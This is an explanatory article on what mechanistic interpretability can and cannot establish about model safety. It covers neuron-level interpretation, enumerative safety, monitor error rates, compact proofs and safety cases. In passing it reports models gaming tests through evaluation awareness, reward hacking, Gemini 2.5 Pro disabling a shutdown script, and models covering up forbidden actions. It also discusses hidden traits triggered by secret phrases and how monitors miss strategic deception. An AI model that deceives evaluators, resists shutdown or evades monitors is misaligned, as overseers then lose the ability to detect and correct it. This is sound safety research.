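In all four families of dense models (those without separate experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number:

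| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Nobody can read 286,000 neurons for every token, even if each one is perfectly labeled. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had only about 235 active latents per token, but its reconstruction error was substantial.

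Goodfire's 92.2% figure also leaves out the shared expert, a part of each MLP layer that processes every token. At each layer, Goodfire kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, and removed none from the shared expert. When inneratom-ai counted the shared expert as well, the share of active neurons kept rose to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together lowered that share to 12% for the same rise in loss.

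The neurons may look clean partly because of how the router sorts tokens. If it sends mostly code to one expert, that expert's neurons will seem to specialize in code. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai hasn't yet run that check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. The planned second part of the study will test the 90% claim directly.

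### One neuron for two Johns

A neuron can respond to unrelated text and still have a consistent effect. Shone and Dunlap, of Anthropic, describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the word "John" both in a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in a question about the author of the fourth Gospel.

Transluce's earlier automated description of when this neuron activates doesn't mention "John". Someone looking only at the inputs would probably call the neuron polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap instead read its output vector with the Jacobian lens, which translates activations into words. When the neuron's activation is negative, it subtracts this vector, which promotes "John".

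They used this method to revisit the three problems that had led researchers away from neurons, and tested their answers by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers:

1. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.
2. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.
3. It does usually take changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represent related concepts.

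The 1% figure describes what a neuron writes on one occasion, so it doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have only one function. A safety monitor still couldn't use the "John" neuron to detect password cracking, because the neuron is also active on questions about the Bible. The result is most useful for working out what a neuron contributes to an answer once researchers have found that the neuron matters.

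### What neurons can do in practice

Tracing circuits also takes less computation with neurons than with SAE latents. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons were as sparse a basis as SAE latents. They found the neurons responsible for an answer using gradients, which measure how a small change in each neuron would affect the output. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model matched a verb to a singular or plural subject.

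They also studied questions like the Dallas one. Small sets of neurons represented particular steps, such as finding the state, and steering them changed the answer. This is similar to Lindsey and colleagues' result, but doesn't require training a transcoder.

Gemma 3 needs up to 286,000 neurons per token to predict ordinary text almost as well as usual. These circuits can be much smaller because each has to account for only one choice, such as "is" or "are". *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that neuron circuits also vary greatly between examples of the same task.

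Intervening on a few neurons can also steer a model. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026) describes a method that changes behaviour using 4 to 32 neurons spread across the layers. The method picks neurons only for their ability to produce the desired behaviour, so its success doesn't show that the model normally uses them to produce that behaviour. But the sets of neurons picked for related concepts overlapped more than those for unrelated ones, which would be surprising if the choices were arbitrary.

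In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons on safety tasks. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons by the text that activates them, their descriptions and the words they promote. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

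SAE latents also did worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful requests, so having labelled data may matter more for this task than the choice between latents and neurons. Goodfire itself used probes in its September work on detecting reward hacking, in which a model exploits the way its developers score a task.

Neurons looked more useful for finding what training had changed. Fine-tuning keeps the same neurons, so Shone and Dunlap could compare each one before and after. These comparisons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that researchers had deliberately given faults. Shone and Dunlap also examined models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A low score on a test of that knowledge would therefore be poor evidence that the model had lost it.

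In experiments with image models, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024, *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*) found that dictionary features were easier for people to interpret than neurons. Cammarata's argument that newer designs have cleaner neurons might explain some of this difference, but testing that would require a direct comparison on the newer models.

### How can 90% and 0.01% both be right?

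*Media Monitor* reports that Jacob Hilton of the non-profit Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. Hilton also thinks Cammarata's essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

The two percentages measure different things. Cammarata's 90% is the share of neuron poles that seem to have one main function. Hilton's 0.01% refers to how much anyone understands of a whole model's workings, including how its neurons combine to produce its behaviour.

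High accuracy on individual neurons can still mean very low accuracy on a whole computation. Suppose a computation uses 100 neurons, and researchers have a 90% chance of describing each one correctly. If the chances are independent, the probability that all 100 descriptions are correct is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. Requiring every description to be correct is too strict, because some mistakes won't matter, but the example shows how quickly errors can accumulate.

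If someone rebuilt the model in the earlier worked example using only the descriptions of its neurons, and its loss rose from 2.0 to 2.9, its reducible loss would be four times as high. Its effective compute would then be about 0.01% of the original training compute, though most of the descriptions could still be individually accurate. Hilton may have had a different measure in mind, but the two figures don't contradict each other.

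Neurons also belong only to the MLP layers, so even a perfect description of every neuron would leave attention unexplained, as circuit tracing does. And if a model has more concepts to represent than neurons, it must represent some of them with combinations of neurons, so a finite list of neurons doesn't provide a finite list of concepts. Cammarata acknowledges that it is still unclear how much combinations matter, and that some readers have taken his claims too far.

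*Media Monitor* reports that Christopher Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Both comments came before Goodfire's technical paper, which partly addresses the complaint about evidence but doesn't show that researchers can combine the neurons into an explanation of a whole model.

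testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a problem that better descriptions of ordinary text may not solve. Researchers want interpretability partly so that they can anticipate what a model will do in unexpected situations, but they judge neurons by how they behave on the text they happen to examine. Goodfire could find the Colorado neuron's rare tornado mode because its text contained examples. If a neuron had another mode that appeared only after a secret phrase, and the phrase wasn't in the text, its description could pass all three of Goodfire's tests and still leave that mode out.

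## Can partial understanding support a claim that a model is safe?

Researchers who examine a model before release might conclude that it has a dangerous trait, that it lacks the trait, or that a monitor will catch the trait often enough in use. Partial understanding can be enough to show that the trait is present, but it gives much weaker evidence that the trait is absent. Showing that a monitor is reliable enough depends more on measuring its error rates than on explaining the model.

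A very incomplete understanding of a model can be enough to expose a problem, as Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 show. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognized one. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to roughly 8%, which showed that the 0% score was misleading.

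The same experiment couldn't have shown that the model was safe, because a rate that stayed at 0% could also have meant that the vector had failed to suppress the model's awareness of the test. Even the 8% doesn't measure how the model behaves in real use, because the vector only partly suppressed that awareness and steering can have side effects.

### The hope of listing every feature

To rule out a trait, researchers have to know that they would have found it if the model had it. Elhage and colleagues hoped to make this possible by listing every feature in a model. With a complete list, researchers could make claims about all of a model's parts, including that none of them does a certain harmful thing. They might also find dangers nobody had thought to look for. This approach became known as enumerative safety.

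A list of a model's features wouldn't be enough to show that it is safe. Elhage and colleagues expected any model that represents the world to represent bad behaviour too. A model that can summarize *Othello*, for instance, must have some way to represent deception. They therefore suggested narrower claims, such as that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits. Supporting such a claim would require a complete account of both the features and their connections, but Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from circuit tracing on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

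Nobody has a complete list of a model's features. The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had no latent for about 40% of London's boroughs, and absorption can stop an existing latent from activating on some inputs that contain its concept.

Even a complete dictionary would be unreliable to search if some of its latents had the wrong names. The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary had about 12 million live latents, so if 99% of their names were accurate, 120,000 would still be wrong. A reviewer who searched for "blackmail" could miss a blackmail latent that a language model had named "formal letters".

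Some harms may have no feature of their own. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) describes GAVEL, a research project that detects threats by combining activation patterns for simple elements, such as "create content" and "personal information". Neither is dangerous alone, but a rule that combines such elements can detect phishing. A reviewer who checked each feature separately could therefore approve them all and miss the harm.

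Checking every combination of latents is impractical, since 12 million latents form about 72 trillion pairs. GAVEL instead uses a shared library of rules for specific threats, similar to the rules security software uses to recognize malicious files. This is a sensible way to catch phishing, but it gives up the search for unforeseen dangers that enumerative safety was meant to provide.

### How much does finding nothing prove?

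Suppose researchers search a model's feature dictionary for signs of a hidden trait. Before the search, they think there is a 10% chance that the model has the trait. If it does, there is a 60% chance that the dictionary covers the trait, and if the dictionary covers it, there is a 50% chance that someone notices. These numbers are invented, and we assume for now that the search never raises a false alarm.

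Among 1,000 such models, 100 would have the trait. The dictionaries would cover it in 60 of those, and the researchers would notice it in 30. They would find nothing in the other 70, and nothing in the 900 models without the trait. So if they find nothing, the chance that the model has the trait anyway is

70 / (70 + 900) ≈ 7.2%

The search has lowered the risk from 10% to 7.2%. Better tools would lower it further, but they have to be very good before the remaining risk is small:

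| Chance that the dictionary covers the trait | Chance of noticing it, if covered | Overall chance of finding it | Risk after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 30% | 7.2% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 5.3% |
| 60% | 100% | 60% | 4.3% |
| 95% | 95% | 90% | 1.1% |
| 5% | 20% | 1% | 9.9% |

The bottom row is a guess at what happens with a rare concept. A dictionary is much less likely to cover a concept that appears once in a billion tokens than a common one. Even if it had a latent for the concept, the researchers might have no examples of text that activates it. A hidden trait could easily be that rare, especially if it appears only after a secret phrase. In that case, finding nothing is almost no evidence that the trait is absent.

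Searching the same dictionary again makes it more likely that someone notices a latent, but doesn't fill the gaps in the dictionary's coverage. Five independent searches would lower the risk to 4.4%, and no number of searches could take it below 4.3%. Five tools that failed independently, each with a 30% chance of finding the trait, would lower the risk to 1.8%. But real tools probably share many failures. In Engels and colleagues' study, for example, larger SAEs mostly did badly on the same contexts as smaller ones.

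Audits of models with planted traits give a rough idea of real detection rates. In the hardest such audit Anthropic has published, AI agents with a natural language autoencoder but no access to the training data found the hidden objective at most 15% of the time. At that rate, finding nothing would lower a 10% risk of a hidden objective to 8.6%.

A positive result is easier to build on than a negative one because it gives researchers a latent to test, whereas after a search that finds nothing they can only search again. Suppose the search also raises a false alarm on 5% of the models without the trait. An alarm would then mean a 40% chance that the model has the trait. Researchers could suppress the latent and check whether the behaviour stops. If this experiment confirmed 90% of real traits and only 5% of false alarms, a confirmation would raise the chance to 92%.

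The 10% is the least well-supported number in the example, because nobody has a large collection of comparable models in which to count hidden traits. People who disagree about it beforehand will mostly still disagree after a search that finds nothing.

### Can an explanation become a guarantee?

Researchers could try to prove something about every input at once instead of searching for a trait. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) did this for small transformers trained to read a few numbers and output the largest. They used explanations of how the models work to prove lower bounds on the models' accuracy.

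Nobody needs to understand a model this small to prove how accurate it is. If it reads four numbers, each with 64 possible values, someone can run it on all 64⁴ inputs, about 16.8 million, and count the right answers. This is impossible for a chatbot, because with 100,000 possible tokens there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens.

An explanation of how the model works makes the proof shorter. Suppose the model attends to the largest number and copies it to the output. Researchers can then check each possible largest number against each smaller one, which takes 2,016 comparisons, instead of checking whole inputs. Next, they calculate the most that the rest of the model could reduce the correct answer's lead over its closest alternative. If copying gives the correct answer a lead of 5 points and the rest of the model could reduce that lead by at most 3, the model must be right on every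 input of that kind. If the rest of the model could reduce the lead by 6, researchers have to count those inputs as possible errors, even if the model gets all of them right.

Proving a bound on a model's behavior is an attractive way to deal with partial understanding. Researchers don't have to assume that the unexplained part is harmless, because the proof allows for the worst it could do. A poor explanation makes the bound weaker but doesn't make it false. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on models trained from 151 random seeds. They found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and that more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds.

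The method has been limited to small models mainly because of what Gross and colleagues call "compounding structureless errors". Once the pattern in a weight matrix has been explained, the rest looks like noise. In practice this noise probably mostly cancels out, but a proof has to cover the case where it adds up in the most damaging way, and these worst-case errors multiply from layer to layer. If each layer could increase the worst-case error by 10%, 50 layers could increase it by a factor of about 117. For a large model, the resulting bound could easily guarantee only that accuracy is at least zero.

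A safety guarantee would also need a mathematical definition of the behaviour it rules out. Deceiving the user is harder to define this way than failing to output the largest number. A proof about average accuracy on one set of inputs also wouldn't rule out a rare failure on another set.

### How good does a monitor have to be?

A monitor checks for a trait while people use the model and raises an alarm when it detects it. Its developers need to know how often the monitor misses the trait and how often it raises a false alarm, but they don't need a list of everything the model might do.

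Suppose developers test a monitor on 300 examples of the trait it is meant to detect, and it catches them all. A monitor that misses 1% of cases would have only about a 5% chance of catching all 300, so the developers can be fairly confident that the miss rate is below 1%. To be equally confident that it is below 0.1%, they would need about 3,000 examples without a miss.

False alarms matter more when the trait is rare. Suppose it appears in 10 out of a million conversations, and the monitor catches 9 of these but also flags 0.1% of the others. Reviewers would get about 1,000 false alarms along with the 9 real ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real.

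These calculations assume that the test examples resemble the cases the monitor will face. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model thinks something like "I should lie now". It could score very well on a benchmark full of such thoughts and still miss strategic deception.

Some traits, such as reward hacking, are now common enough that researchers can collect examples and count how many a probe misses. Goodfire's probes for reward hacking pick up a clear internal signal in real time. If nobody has yet seen a trait in ordinary use, researchers have to train models to have it, and a miss rate measured on those models may not apply to a model that developed the trait on its own.

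The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute states that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood. It also warns that some of the most useful techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

### Is looking inside more reliable than watching behaviour?

The most ambitious case for interpretability starts from the weakness of behavioural tests. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2025), compares questioning a model about deception to asking people whether they are terrorists. Their answers may be of some use, but nobody should rely on them. He wants something like an MRI scan for models, with a high probability of finding problems such as deception, power-seeking and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Developers would scan a model, train it to correct whatever they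 found, and scan it again.

Amodei strongly expected interpretability to reach this point within 5 to 10 years, but worried that extremely powerful AI might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

In "The Urgency of Interpretability," Dario Amodei writes that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. (Only about 12 million of the 30 million features were live.) He argues that partial progress is still useful because every advance makes it easier to look inside models and diagnose their problems.

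Scanning a model for known features is useful even if those features explain only part of it, because any problem found is worth knowing about, whatever the scan missed. There is less reason to trust a scan that finds nothing, especially if developers kept retraining the model until that happened. The retraining may have removed the problem, or only the signs of it that the scan can detect.

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, used to believe that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Nanda calls this "an isolated demand for rigor". He argues that people correctly point out that a deceptive model could fake its behaviour, but don't apply the same standard to tools for reading its internals, which also make serious errors. Nanda suggests a 99.9% chance of stopping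 a catastrophe as a rough standard for "highly reliable", and expects that neither interpretability nor testing behaviour will become that reliable for superintelligent systems without a major breakthrough.

Much of Nanda's pessimism comes from the difficulty of proving a negative. Researchers who find no deception circuit may have missed one, and it is unclear whether they would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of the model to rule one out.

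In the discussion under Nanda's post, one commenter suggested getting around this by running only the part of a model that researchers understand. If they understood 99.9% of it, they could leave out the 0.1% where a deception circuit might be. Another commenter replied that no explanation so far had accounted for more than about 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts of a model that it covered. A further reply was that a reconstruction from an SAE may carry more information than researchers realize, for example in the exact strengths of its latents.

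The proposal would also greatly reduce a model's performance today, judging by how much worse GPT-4 performed when an SAE's reconstructions replaced the model's activations at just one layer.

Nanda still wants companies to use interpretability, but as one safeguard among several. The others would include reading a model's written reasoning, checking whether many copies of it answer the same questions consistently, and staging situations designed to expose bad behavior. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda also described becoming "a big convert to probes", a simple technique that works.

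The value of an extra safeguard depends on whether it fails in the same cases as the others. Suppose a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning misses 20% of dangerous actions, and so does a monitor that reads its activations. If they fail independently, only 4% of dangerous actions get past both. If they fail in exactly the same cases, 20% still do, so the second monitor adds nothing. One commenter on Nanda's post argued for expecting some independence, because companies work hard to train a model's outputs to sound friendly, so its internals may show more accurately what it is doing.

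In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that years of work have failed to provide insight into AI behaviour because researchers wrongly assume they can explain such a complex system by working up from small, simple mechanisms. They would rather start with a model's high-level representations and work down. An earlier essay, *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, argues that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it.

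*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* answers a related complaint, that the field has produced no major innovations. It lists improvements that came from interpretability, including better image classifiers and better language model designs. These successes are real, but they don't show that anyone can certify a model as safe.

OpenAI found a latent that controls emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, and Anthropic traced Claude Opus 4.6's unexpected replies in Russian to faulty training data. These later results make Hendrycks and Hiscott's claim that mechanistic interpretability has "failed to provide insight" look too strong. Their doubts about understanding a model by working up from its small parts have held up better, because circuits of latents vary a great deal between examples of the same task, and directions computed from labelled examples have often outperformed latents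 that an SAE found without labels.

### Two leading teams change strategy

On December 1, 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Nanda and colleagues were disappointed by the progress of such work, including their own. SAEs still had a significant error that showed "no signs of going away". Most existing techniques also worked poorly on the behaviour that now matters most, that of large models doing long tasks with tools and extended reasoning. The team wanted its research to be useful within about 10 years, and gave particular weight to the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive within two to five.

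The team now starts with a safety problem and looks for a task on today's models that would show whether a method helps. It tries the simplest methods first. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down, which looked like an attempt at self-preservation. Nanda and colleagues read the model's written reasoning and found it was confused about whether to finish its task or allow the shutdown. When they changed the prompt to make clear that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they didn't need to look at its activations.

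The Sonnet 4.5 experiment also influenced their thinking, because the most effective steering vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better despite years of research into them.

Some researchers think this change gives up too much. One commenter on the announcement argued that nobody could have predicted the benefits of Newton's or Darwin's work, and that asking for results within 10 years steers people away from such discoveries. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that interpretability work is slower and more expensive than testing behaviour. If researchers judge both by the same practical results, the projects that survive may not be the ones that produce understanding. Nanda and colleagues accept that some of the field should pursue open-ended research, but disagree among themselves about how much. They don't rule out that full reverse-engineering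 could eventually work.

Anthropic announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main goal had been to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. By December 3, 2026, the team had shifted towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Watching a model's outputs may be getting less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This weakens one of the alternatives Nanda recommended in 2025 and makes tools that read activations more valuable, even if they are no more accurate than before.

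The other main reason is that there are now real incidents to investigate. Lindsey mentions models that attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" and what led it to act. They can make progress without a complete account of the model, because they already know that something went wrong.

Lindsey reports that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its activity into text is proving easier. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This is well short of Amodei's goal for 2027, with about a year left to reach it.

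### Interpretability in safety cases and system cards

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024), Anthropic's Roger Grosse outlined how a company might argue that a more capable future model wouldn't carry out sabotage. One sketch relied on interpretability, another on restrictions that would stop the model from doing serious damage even if it tried, and the third on an analysis of whether training had given it any incentive to try. All three arguments were hypothetical, and Grosse didn't claim that any existing model satisfied them.

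Interpretability can provide all of a safety argument or only part of it. If a company claims that its model is safe because a search of its features found no sign of sabotage, the claim depends entirely on that search, and a 30% chance of finding a tendency to sabotage is far too low. But suppose restrictions on the model already block 95% of possible sabotage, and an interpretability-based monitor catches half of the rest. The monitor cuts the share that succeeds from 5% to 2.5%, which is useful even though nobody could rely on the monitor alone.

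Interpretability has often been most useful for checking other evidence, such as the test results that companies publish in a new model's system card. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to find cases in which the model recognized that it was being tested but did not say so.

A lack of suspicious explanations was not used as proof that Opus 4.6 was safe. If anything, these cases weakened the evidence for its safety from its good behaviour on tests.

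Amodei thought in 2025 that it was too early for governments to make companies scan their models, since it wasn't clear what a law should require. He instead favoured requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before a release. But for outsiders to judge a claim that a model lacks some trait, a company would have to report both its findings and how often the same search finds that trait in models known to have it.
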